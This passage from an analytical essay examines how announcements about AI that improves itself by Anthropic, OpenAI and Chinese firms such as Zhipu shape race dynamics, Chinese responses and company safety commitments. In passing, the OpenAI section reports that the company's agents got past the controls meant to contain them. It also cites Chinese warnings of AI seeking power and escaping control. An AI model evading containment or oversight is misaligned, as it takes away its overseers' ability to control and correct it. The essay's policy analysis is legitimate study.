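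Developers can also speed up by shortening the time between AI generations. When R is 1.5 and research is otherwise very fast, the extra progress from a small improvement doubles about every ten months if a generation takes six months, and about every five months if it takes three. Safety tests take up part of each generation, so a hurried developer would be tempted to shorten the tests.

Sharing methods can raise the danger even if no single developer is close to the threshold. For example, two developers might each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and another 0.4 from adopting each other's improvements, for a total of 1.1. In one set of illustrative scenarios, an open network of developers takes 2.8 years to get from roughly human-level AI to far more capable systems, while competing blocs that put in 50% more effort but share less take about 4.4 years. This is a reason to keep methods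 secret, but most announcements about automated research disclose few of them.

### What an announcement changes in the models

An announcement can change several of the beliefs on which these models depend.

| What the rival changes its mind about | Example of an announcement | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | OpenAI saying it had reached its research intern goal | Falls if the rival now sees what its own work could achieve |
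| The lead | Anthropic reporting that Claude leads 26% of its research and development | Falls if the race looks close, rises if the lead looks large |
| Enmity | Anthropic arguing for a durable American lead | Falls |
| Monitoring | METR publishing its assessment of Anthropic | Rises if it confirms restraint, may fall if it reveals racing |
| Risk of disaster | Anthropic warning that people could lose control of self-improving AI | Usually rises |

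One announcement can make the lead look larger and also increase enmity. If the apparent lead rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.3. When capabilities are public and the lead is too small for complete safety, safety falls whenever enmity rises by a larger proportion than the lead. Nobody has measured enmity between governments on this scale, so we can use the model to estimate the direction of a change in safety but not its size.

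A warning about disaster usually encourages restraint, but it can encourage a rival to continue if the rival thinks the danger will remain whether or not anyone stops. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, considers a technology that stays dangerous even if development stops at its current level. A firm should then stop when the growth in its profits from further development falls below the increase in risk divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing risk. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1, further development adds risk at a rate of 0.2, and the firm's profits would grow at a rate of 0.5. If the existing risk is 0.1, the threshold is 1 and the firm should stop. If the existing risk is 0.9, the threshold is only 0.2 and the firm should continue, because the high existing risk already leaves it with less expected future profit to lose.

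A warning that more development would be dangerous therefore gives a rival a better reason to stop than a warning that disaster is likely anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly gave the first kind of warning about self-improvement, because they were describing systems that nobody had yet built.

The effect of combining a warning with rivalry framing depends on how dangerous the rival already thought the work was. If safety research ran at half of full speed, a warning that raised the perceived risk from 0.4 to 0.6 would make pacing possible, when previously only racing was. But racing would also remain possible, and the rival would race if the rivalry framing convinced it that the American company would.

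## How China has read and answered the announcements

During 2026, American companies warned that self-improving AI could escape human control, and some of them also asked Washington to keep advanced chips away from China. Chinese readers could take either message as the sincere one. Chinese academics, state media and officials responded mostly by writing about the companies' motives for speaking, and less about the progress the companies reported. Several Chinese companies also announced their own projects to make AI improve itself during this period, and the dates of those projects help to show whether American announcements prompted them.

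### Fudan's three explanations

Thirteen days after Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). The centre attributes Anthropic's post to a mixture of technical concern, publicity for a share offering and competition between states. The Fudan researchers relay the company's technical argument and its figures for code, but also cite critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who saw only faster programming under human supervision.

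They base their commercial explanation on timing. Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, filed confidentially to sell shares on 1 June, and published its warning on 4 June. The figures that made self-improvement look close also made Anthropic look ahead to investors. Amodei was not among the thousands of people who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

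The political explanation concerns Anthropic's work for American security agencies. The company bars customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Fudan researchers point out that these limits mainly protect people in the United States and do not cover most foreign military and intelligence work. They warn that a company-led pause could become "a rhetorical tool in state competition".

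They also read more into the post than Anthropic had written. Their title describes Anthropic as calling for a pause, but in the sentence they quote, Anthropic says only that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development. Five days after the post, Anthropic released two new models. The release would look hypocritical if the company had demanded an immediate halt, but it is consistent with an offer to slow down once others did. A foreign reader's trust in the speaker can therefore depend on a small difference in wording.

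The Fudan analysis mainly questions whether a pause could work, because companies can train models secretly in private data centres, and models would change several times before negotiators finished. It predicts that no major power will restrict itself voluntarily. It says this of states in general, though, and does not argue for Chinese acceleration or use Anthropic's figures to argue that China should spend more. It concentrates on what a rival might learn about intentions from an announcement.

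### A call to slow down, with chip controls attached

Official reactions were sharper after Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei also wanted Washington to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, act against smugglers, and stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely.

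Two days later the Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). It also argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control (Anadolu Ajansı, *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*). Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, was milder, saying that everyone should promote open and inclusive development and criticising the stoking of fear and confrontation.

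Global Times returned to the subject on 18 September with *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), which accused American companies of asking for a slowdown while speeding up work on computing power, new models and share offerings. It concluded that the companies wanted to keep their dominance of the market. Some American critics had already made much of the same criticism.

Chinese state media have published at least one call to slow down. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview in which Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said it was better to slow down a little and lay a solid foundation for safety. Zeng wanted to prevent an arms race and thought countries with advanced AI had a greater responsibility to avoid reckless development. The interviewer was a commentator for People's Daily, the Communist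 Party's main newspaper, but China Daily noted that the views were not necessarily its own.

Zeng and Amodei both asked for slower development, but only Amodei asked for measures against China. The contrast suggests that Amodei was received poorly in Beijing largely because he framed AI development as a rivalry. The comparison is imperfect because state media might have distrusted any American executive, and Zeng's appeal was not part of a plan that rival companies had endorsed. Still, anyone in Beijing who wanted to dismiss Amodei's safety argument could quote his paragraphs about chips.

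### What Chinese security officials fear

One fear Chinese officials have about advanced AI is that the United States will use it against China. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He called for stronger AI security across the board.

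Chen treated private companies' products as a national threat, much as the Chinese military researchers cited by Patell and Guest had treated AlphaGo. A report that Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research could look like a gain for the American state, just as a victory at Go could. But Chen was warning about what existing models could do to Chinese networks, and he asked for better defences rather than faster research.

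The other fear is that AI will escape everyone's control, and Chinese regulators wrote about it before the American announcements of 2025 and 2026. In September 2024, a safety framework issued under the guidance of China's internet regulator said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A revised version in September 2025 added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, an idea similar to an intelligence explosion. OpenAI announced its dates for an automated researcher the following month.

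President Xi Jinping has since taken up the subject, saying at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

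It is uncertain how much the article reveals about policy. Some Chinese readers take its term 智能爆发 more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence, and some may regard the article as the journal's own opinion. In the models of the previous section, a government that sees more danger in racing has more reason to hold back, but only if it believes its restraint would make a difference. The article warns of danger but does not call for slowing down, so it is also compatible with wanting to reach the dangerous technology first and control it.

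### What the dates rule out

An American announcement cannot have caused an earlier Chinese statement, so the table sets the main Chinese statements beside the most recent American ones about AI that helps build AI.

| Date | Chinese statement | Latest American statement before it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Eddie Wu of Alibaba presents a roadmap towards superintelligence | Amodei's essay, January 2025 |
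| March 2026 | Luo Fuli of Xiaomi predicts that "self-evolution" will be the biggest trend in AI | OpenAI's target dates, October 2025 |
| 11 July 2026 | Tang Jie of Zhipu announces work on "fully self training" | Anthropic's figures on code, June 2026 |
| Mid-September 2026 | 35 Chinese researchers publish a roadmap to RSI | OpenAI's research intern, 6 September 2026 |
| 17 September 2026 | Zhipu reports its first result on RSI | OpenAI's research intern, 6 September 2026 |
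| Early November 2026 | ModelBest reports that an agent wrote faster low-level code | Anthropic's 26% figure, September 2026 |
| By 21 November 2026 | Tencent's chief AI scientist calls RSI "a very plain idea" | Unclear, because the exact date is uncertain |

Wu spoke a month before OpenAI set its dates, and Luo spoke three months before Anthropic published its figures. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo told policymakers and investors at a state-backed technology forum in Beijing that developers had begun to see "an implementable and actionable path" to self-evolution. She explained that Chinese developers were already using models that could write and test code, so they could see the opportunity in their own work.

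*The Last AI Built by Humans* is a roadmap by Chinese researchers at leading universities and technology companies (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). It has 35 authors and describes five levels of self-improvement, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). The report was public by 16 September, ten days after OpenAI said it had an automated intern. A group of that size probably needed longer than ten days to agree on a plan, so the work is unlikely to have begun as a reply to OpenAI.

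This evidence favours a common cause, the arrival of better models in both countries, but it does not show that Chinese companies ignored American ones. Amodei had written about AI building smarter AI in January 2025, before any of the statements in the table, and Wu's roadmap was about superintelligence in general. The American announcements of June and September 2026 came too late to be the origin of Chinese interest, but they may have strengthened it or made companies more eager to talk about it.

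### Zhipu's plan and the million-chip clusters

The clearest sign of American influence comes from Zhipu, a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.ai. 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) reproduces founder Tang Jie's letter to staff of 11 July 2026. Tang proposed that the company concentrate for two years on longer tasks, systems of cooperating agents, "fully self training", and safety, rather than chase short-term revenue. In self-training, models would produce their own training data, learn by competing against each other, and rewrite the system's code inside a secure test environment. Tang wanted progress to no longer be constrained by the physical limits of human engineers.

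He also wrote that when leading companies abroad, meaning American ones, start to build clusters of one or two million chips, their real purpose is very likely to let models train themselves. He was arguing that speed matters most, because faster iteration opens a gap of a whole generation between competitors.

Tang had drawn a conclusion about automation from the construction of computing clusters, which by itself is weak evidence of what the chips are for. He could have learned their purpose from American announcements. Altman had said in October 2025 that OpenAI's AI intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and Anthropic had described how models take over research. Tang did not mention either statement, so this is a guess about his reasoning. If it is right, he found the effort credible because of the clusters and learned its purpose from the announcements.

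Two days before the letter, Zhipu placed new shares worth HK$31.375 billion, about $4 billion, and said it would spend the proceeds by the end of 2027, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026). In the article's interpretation, the letter explains where that money would go. The plan firmly commits money, but it cannot be confidently attributed to American announcements. Tang had investors to satisfy, and pointing to huge American clusters may have helped him justify a plan he already preferred. The sum is also small by American standards, since Anthropic had raised about 16 times as much in its May round.

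Tang's letter also cites American behaviour as a reason for caution. He noted that companies abroad had held back full releases of their most advanced models because of the risks, and that their leaders had warned of a change in the global balance of power. He concluded that work on superintelligence and on aligning it had to advance together, and he promised to spend on the order of 10 billion yuan on interpretability, the study of how models reach their decisions. If Zhipu keeps that promise, American warnings will have helped justify more safety research in China. However, Tang had only announced the plan, and he ended the same letter by saying that failing to reach the summit is failure.

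On 17 September, eleven days after OpenAI's post about its research intern, Zhipu published its first result on recursive self-improvement (RSI). 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026) reports that an agent running on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model had built the software that serves a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to users. The agent worked on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. It looked for bottlenecks, rewrote low-level code, ran tests and used the results to choose its next change. In less than two weeks, the system was handling three times as much work as at the start, and Zhipu said the system's cost per unit of text was comparable to that of mainstream NVIDIA chips.

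The comparison with NVIDIA is more informative than the threefold gain, because a first working version is often slow and easy to improve. The system also served real users, who sent it more than 62 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models process) in six days. But making a model cheaper to run is engineering, which is near the lowest level of research work. Zhipu acknowledged that its system could not yet design and train the next model by itself.

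Tang had announced the programme in July, so OpenAI's post cannot explain why Zhipu did this work, though it might explain why Zhipu published when it did. Tang released the result on X, which Beijing blocks in mainland China, so he evidently wanted foreign readers. Tang's July letter used the term "self-evolving" systems, while the September result was labelled RSI, a term that Anthropic's post had made prominent. 澎湃新闻, a Shanghai news outlet, listed the result with Anthropic's 80% and OpenAI's intern and described RSI as the next high ground that leading laboratories were fighting for. American announcements had at least given Chinese companies and journalists a standard for comparison.

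A published comparison of this kind puts pressure on Chinese companies, because one that says nothing about RSI may look as if it is falling behind, whatever its engineers are doing. In early November, 钛媒体's *中国人造出了那台“造AI的光刻机”吗？* reported that ForgeKernel, an unattended agent presented as part of the Chinese company ModelBest's work on RSI, had written a version of one of DeepSeek's core routines that ran 9.8% faster. Developers have tuned such routines for years, and a faster one is a very small part of a self-improving system, but calling the work RSI places it in the same contest as Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

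A budget, computing plan or policy document that cited an American announcement as its reason would be better evidence of an effect on the Chinese state than the public remarks by Chen and Guo. Chen asked for stronger security and Guo for openness, and neither asked for faster automation of AI research. It remains unclear whether planners in Beijing had the announcements in mind when they allocated money or chips.

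### Chip controls as another cause

American export controls are an older and stronger reason than the announcements for China to build up its own AI industry. Cai Cuihong, a Fudan professor and deputy director of the centre that analysed Anthropic's post, traces the controls through three administrations in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (Guancha.cn, 2026). The first Trump administration restricted particular companies, such as Huawei. In 2022 the Biden administration limited China's access to advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment, and in 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment and software. The second Trump administration has also tried to make other countries adopt American AI.

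These measures give Chinese companies a reason to automate that is unrelated to announcements. A company that cannot buy enough of NVIDIA's best chips has to get more out of Chinese ones, whose software is less mature. Skilled engineers can improve that software by hand, but slowly, so an agent that rewrites low-level code for a new chip would help. Zhipu's first example of RSI was an agent of this kind, which the company would have wanted even if Anthropic had never published a figure.

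Cai expects pressure to raise China's costs at first, then prompt a push to replace foreign products, and produce a leap in capability only after a long process, if at all. If Chinese companies merely duplicate each other's work or settle for inferior substitutes, the controls could make the gap permanent. She notes that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came close to the best American models despite the controls, though its developers acknowledged that it still lagged behind.

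Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* notes that President Trump announced in December 2025 that his administration would license exports of NVIDIA's H200 and other advanced chips. Chinese statements about self-improvement became more frequent in the following months, though Chinese effort might have eased if a shortage of American chips were the main driver. Chip controls could still be a cause, because Washington could tighten them again, and a government that has learned it can be cut off will keep building its own supply. Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* reports that China had previously declined to buy NVIDIA's weaker H20 chips even after the Trump administration made them available.

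Restrictions on models may have had a similar effect to restrictions on chips. A month before Tang wrote his letter, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Tang wrote that advanced AI should not belong to a few people, or be something that a few rules could take back at any time. He did not name the order, but his readers could easily have made the connection. Losing access to an American model gives a Chinese developer a more immediate reason to build its own than a claim about how much code that model writes.

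The chip controls probably explain why Chinese companies work so hard on domestic chips and efficient software. They are a weaker explanation for why so many companies began to talk about self-improving AI in 2026, since the most important controls were several years old by then. Better coding agents fit that timing more closely. Announcements are the least likely of the three to have started the Chinese effort, but they may have affected how companies described it and how urgent it seemed.

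Export controls on chips complicate Anthropic's argument for a durable lead. They limit how fast China can respond to an announcement, because automated research uses large numbers of chips, but they also support the Chinese interpretation that American companies discuss safety in order to hold China back. A company that asks for tighter controls around the time it announces rapid progress therefore gives China more reason to race, even though China would have fewer chips to do it.

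### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

Many specialists think Beijing and American AI companies want different things. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, often exchanges views with Chinese ministries. His September 2025 essay, *China's AI Strategy*, compares American developers to Daoists seeking immortality, because they expect a general model to reach sudden enlightenment and hope to get there before China. He contrasts this with "AI plus", the policy of applying AI in factories, mines, ports and hospitals, and describes Chinese AI as more like an experienced craftsman than a god.

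Others give similar accounts. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, wrote in her introduction to Di's essay that the Chinese leadership so far seemed to favour this pragmatic approach. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Cognitive Revolution that Chinese developers cared less about an intelligence explosion than about useful products. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a New York Times podcast, that it is hard to call the competition a race because the two countries have such different goals.

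These descriptions fit the government better than they fit companies such as Zhipu. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* that by November 2026, Tang was calling RSI a critical path to AGI while also warning of new risks to human oversight. Cai calls the contrast between American research and Chinese applications "excessively binary", because China is also strengthening its work on the most advanced models. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but are less convinced about superintelligence.

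Investment figures support the view that the contest is unequal. Cai cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that private investment in AI in 2025 was about 23 times as high in the United States as in China. She warns that this is not the whole picture, because the figure leaves out Chinese state funds and public spending on infrastructure. Even so, a government determined to reach superintelligence first would have reason to close such a gap quickly. But a lack of advanced chips would limit what the extra money could buy, so low spending may reflect China's constraints as well as its aims.

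Beijing may now see China's best models as strategic assets. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report of 7 July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to them. The American order restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's models had come less than four weeks earlier. Such limits would be consistent with racing, but a government might also impose them for security reasons while putting most of its effort into applications.

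The preference for applications may depend on a belief, which American companies have been undermining, that the breakthrough they hope for might never arrive. Di held this view in 2025 and expected a financial bubble to burst first. An official who agrees with him has no reason to join a race for that breakthrough. Each credible report that AI is speeding up AI research weakens that position, even if the report never mentions China. Officials in Beijing can dismiss American figures as marketing, but they will find it harder to dismiss results from Zhipu's cluster, which they can inspect.

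## Effects on American companies and policy

Chinese officials publish little about why they fund AI research, so outsiders mostly guess whether American announcements influence them. American companies explain more of their decisions in public. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a safety commitment and gave competition as one of its reasons, while OpenAI stopped some of its training with weeks left before a deadline it had set itself.

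### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The new version lists the measures Anthropic will take whatever other companies do. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

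Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping training alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

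In a post accompanying the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. It often could not determine from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The strictest safeguards in the old policy might also be impossible for one company to build, and a report by the research organisation RAND had found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

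Only the argument about competitors involves race pressure, and Anthropic wrote that the situation described in that argument had not yet arisen. It gave up the commitment because it expected to be in such a race later. In explaining the change, Anthropic did not mention China, single out any competitor, or cite OpenAI's target for an automated researcher, which had been public for four months.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models, which are roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If every competitor close to such a model has strong precautions, Anthropic will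 delay if necessary to match them.

This leaves out a close race against at least one careless competitor, even though in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader gives up the most safety when the race is close.

The wording also lets announcements directly affect safety. The first commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and a competitor's report of strong progress is evidence against such a lead. An exaggerated report from OpenAI or Zhipu could therefore release Anthropic from a duty to wait. A competitor that publicly demonstrated good safeguards could have the opposite effect, by helping to trigger the second commitment. Both effects follow from the policy's text, but it is not known whether Anthropic has ever applied it this way.

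The old commitment resembled what Fearon calls "tying one's hands". Semafor reports that an Anthropic board member compared it to tying the company to a mast. Anthropic drew some criticism for breaking it, but other companies and governments still have a reason to discount its next promise.

AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* warns of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which encourages companies to loosen them further. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) provides some evidence of a wider retreat. It covers a report that found that companies across the industry were weakening their pledges, and that several that once broadly prohibited military work now do it. However, the companies may be responding to the same political climate rather than to each other.

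A company's public safety commitment may also lead competitors to do the same. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first safety policy. Anthropic had hoped for this and takes some credit for it. The timing is consistent with its claim, though Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, safety researchers,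 and accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible.

When CAIS released the statement, it accused Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning everyone else about it, abandoning its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic did abandon those commitments. The statement also says that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly". That is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced on its website with a long explanation.

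Anthropic had in effect answered the accusation of racing before anyone signed the statement, arguing in both February and June that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead. This explains why a company might build something it considers dangerous, but any company in a race could make the same argument. The argument is stronger if Anthropic really is more careful than its competitors. The signatories evidently doubt that it is, and the February change gave them a reason to.

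The charge about investors suggests that announcements could speed up AI development even if rivals infer nothing from them. A company that reports rapid automation may find it easier to raise money, which it can spend on chips and staff. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share offering raised more than $81 billion, a record, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The $81 billion is about 20 times what Zhipu raised in July. Investors had many other reasons to buy, including Anthropic's sales, so it is impossible to say how much its reports on self-improvement added to the total.

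### OpenAI's pauses and its 2028 target

OpenAI paused parts of its training more than once between July and October 2026 but kept its public target of an automated researcher by March 2028. Its agents had got past the controls meant to contain them, and one of its unreleased models appeared capable of dangerous cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the first slowdown. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in mid-August. The company also began monitoring far more of its models' activity, which took extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work used. With a fixed number of chips, that would cut the monitored work by about a sixth.

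OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to one incident, and its internal safety framework had already committed it to a pause (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI therefore kept a written commitment when it had to act on it, in the same year that Anthropic gave one up.

The two-week pause was short compared with the 19 months then left before March 2028, so it hardly tests whether a public target makes a company less willing to stop. The target for an automated research intern is a slightly better test, because it was due in September. OpenAI still paused that summer, but it judged for itself whether it had met the target, so pausing added little risk of missing it. A company that faced an outside examiner on a fixed date would feel more pressure to keep going.

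On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, the model it was worried about. In the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning it studied fell by 59.2%, while the computing power for other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculates that the increase offset about 85% of the fall. It published only percentages, so the relative amounts below are derived from them, with the original amount for Astra-class models set at 100.

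| Models | Before the restriction | The week after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 100 | 41 |
| All others | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

The total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI thinks researchers probably moved work to other models while they could not use Astra, and its staff described doing so.

A restriction on one model is therefore very different from a pause in AI research. It can still make people safer if the danger comes mainly from that model. OpenAI also moved its safety and alignment work into the more secure environment first. But the other experiments may have produced methods that will make the next model stronger. A foreign government that monitored only the electricity use of OpenAI's data centres would have seen almost no change, and might have concluded that the company was bluffing about slowing down.

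Anthropic did not follow, saying in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It may have believed that its own safeguards were good enough, since the failures had happened at OpenAI. But less than a month later, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded from Anthropic's August statement that slowing down alone would make it fall behind, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

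### How a Chinese plan entered the American debate

Foreign announcements can also change American arguments about slowing down. When Eddie Wu presented Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence in September 2025, ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025) called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* reported that some people in the United States had noticed, and that Americans had often seen China as more interested in applying AI. The speech challenged that view, though it revealed little about what Alibaba could already do.

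The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) cited Alibaba's plan to argue against a moratorium in the United States. It reasoned that stopping alone would be foolish because a company on the other side had declared its aim. Critics of American announcements expect Beijing to reason the same way.

But Americans were making this argument long before Wu spoke. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to ideas that became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release in 2022. Several policy advisers came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. These beliefs implied that the United States had to stop China from building it first. Alibaba's plan gave supporters of this strategy a new example, but that doesn't mean it persuaded anyone to adopt the strategy.

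The argument came up again in September 2026, when American politicians reacted to Amodei's call for a slowdown. On 15 September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that companies should be accountable for what they build, but that staying ahead of China was important. A day later, Qi (2026) quoted both men in a Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. The Chinese experts cited in the article concluded from the American debate that both those who wanted to slow down and those who refused to were trying to contain China.

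People can take rivalry with China seriously without concluding that America must hurry. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), an AEI commentary from the same week, argues that if the United States is considering a slowdown, it needs to get serious about making sure that China shows restraint too. AEI had previously used Alibaba's plan to argue against a halt, but this commentary sets out conditions under which slowing down could work.

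### Washington and the June warning

David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, replied scathingly to Anthropic's post of 4 June on self-improvement. He listed the company's warnings, pointed out that it was racing ahead anyway, and told it, "you want the government to save us from... you" (Outlook Business, 2026). He had earlier accused Anthropic of using safety to bring in rules that would slow its competitors, which the company denies. Outlook Business describes Sacks as a former adviser, so his reply is weak evidence of what the administration thought.

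Gary Marcus, one of the critics cited by the Fudan researchers, called Anthropic's offer to pause a "cost-free piece of rhetoric". He was mostly right, because Anthropic risked little by offering to stop under conditions that seemed unlikely to arise. But the company's February policy had already committed it to delay if its competitors had strong safety measures, so the offer had at least some basis in its own rules.

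Government actions around the same date are harder to interpret. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, two days before the warning, so the warning cannot have caused it. The Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's models on 12 June, eight days after the warning but only three days after Anthropic released two new models. The department might have been worried about self-improvement, the models' usefulness for cyberattacks, or something else, and the dates are not enough to determine which. Its order limited who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to develop them faster or more slowly.

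A company can avoid presenting AI development as an international rivalry and still have its readers raise the subject. In an analysis published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Gordon Goldstein supports Anthropic's warning but notes that the word "China" never appears in the company's discussion of how to manage self-improvement. He sees China as perhaps the greatest barrier to controlling the technology and criticises Anthropic for leaving it out.

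By the autumn the government was also asking for some restraint. On 29 September President Trump published an accord on AI signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its safety commitments as voluntary. Voluntary commitments are consistent with Johnson's view that companies can regulate themselves, and they left each company free to choose its own speed.

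### American competitors or China?

An American company may rush because it fears another American company or China. These motives are hard to separate because the same new model helps against both rivals. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, said the two companies cared more about beating each other and global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

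Spending suggests that American competitors matter more to American companies than Chinese ones do. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned just over $53 billion over three years. That averages about $160 billion for each of the four American companies, against $18 billion a year for Alibaba. An American company could stay ahead of Alibaba while spending far less, but it could not keep up with Microsoft. The comparison is rough, since much of the money pays for ordinary cloud services and Alibaba is only one of China's AI developers.

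The companies also compete with each other for investors, customers and researchers, and they would do so even without Chinese rivals. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as hurrying to sell shares in the same year, each hoping to reach investors first.

If Anthropic's American competitors disappeared and its Chinese competitors were far enough behind, Anthropic's policy would commit it to wait until it could show that its most capable models were safe. American competitors are therefore a large part of the reason this commitment doesn't apply. This reasoning is weaker if the best Chinese models are only slightly behind, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared to be, because a close Chinese competitor would also keep the commitment from applying, as OpenAI does.

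Some of the speed may have little to do with rivals. METR thought that help from AI explained much of Anthropic's acceleration, and a company with no competitors would still want its researchers to get more done. Any company would also look for another use for idle chips as expensive as OpenAI's, so the 85% offset is not by itself a sign of race pressure. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, but thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was "the need to build defensive systems". Those defences would be useful against anyone's dangerous AI, including OpenAI's own.

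Competition with China seems to influence policy in Washington more than it influences how fast the companies move. Johnson used it to argue against a moratorium, and Bessent used it to argue for staying ahead. In February Anthropic blamed the government's focus on competitiveness for the lack of progress on safety rules. Without such rules, each company has to decide whether to slow down while its competitors continue, so rivalry with China can prolong a commercial race that it did not start. A model that Anthropic rushed out to beat OpenAI would still worry Chinese officials as much as one built to beat China.

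## Earlier technology programmes announced to beat a rival

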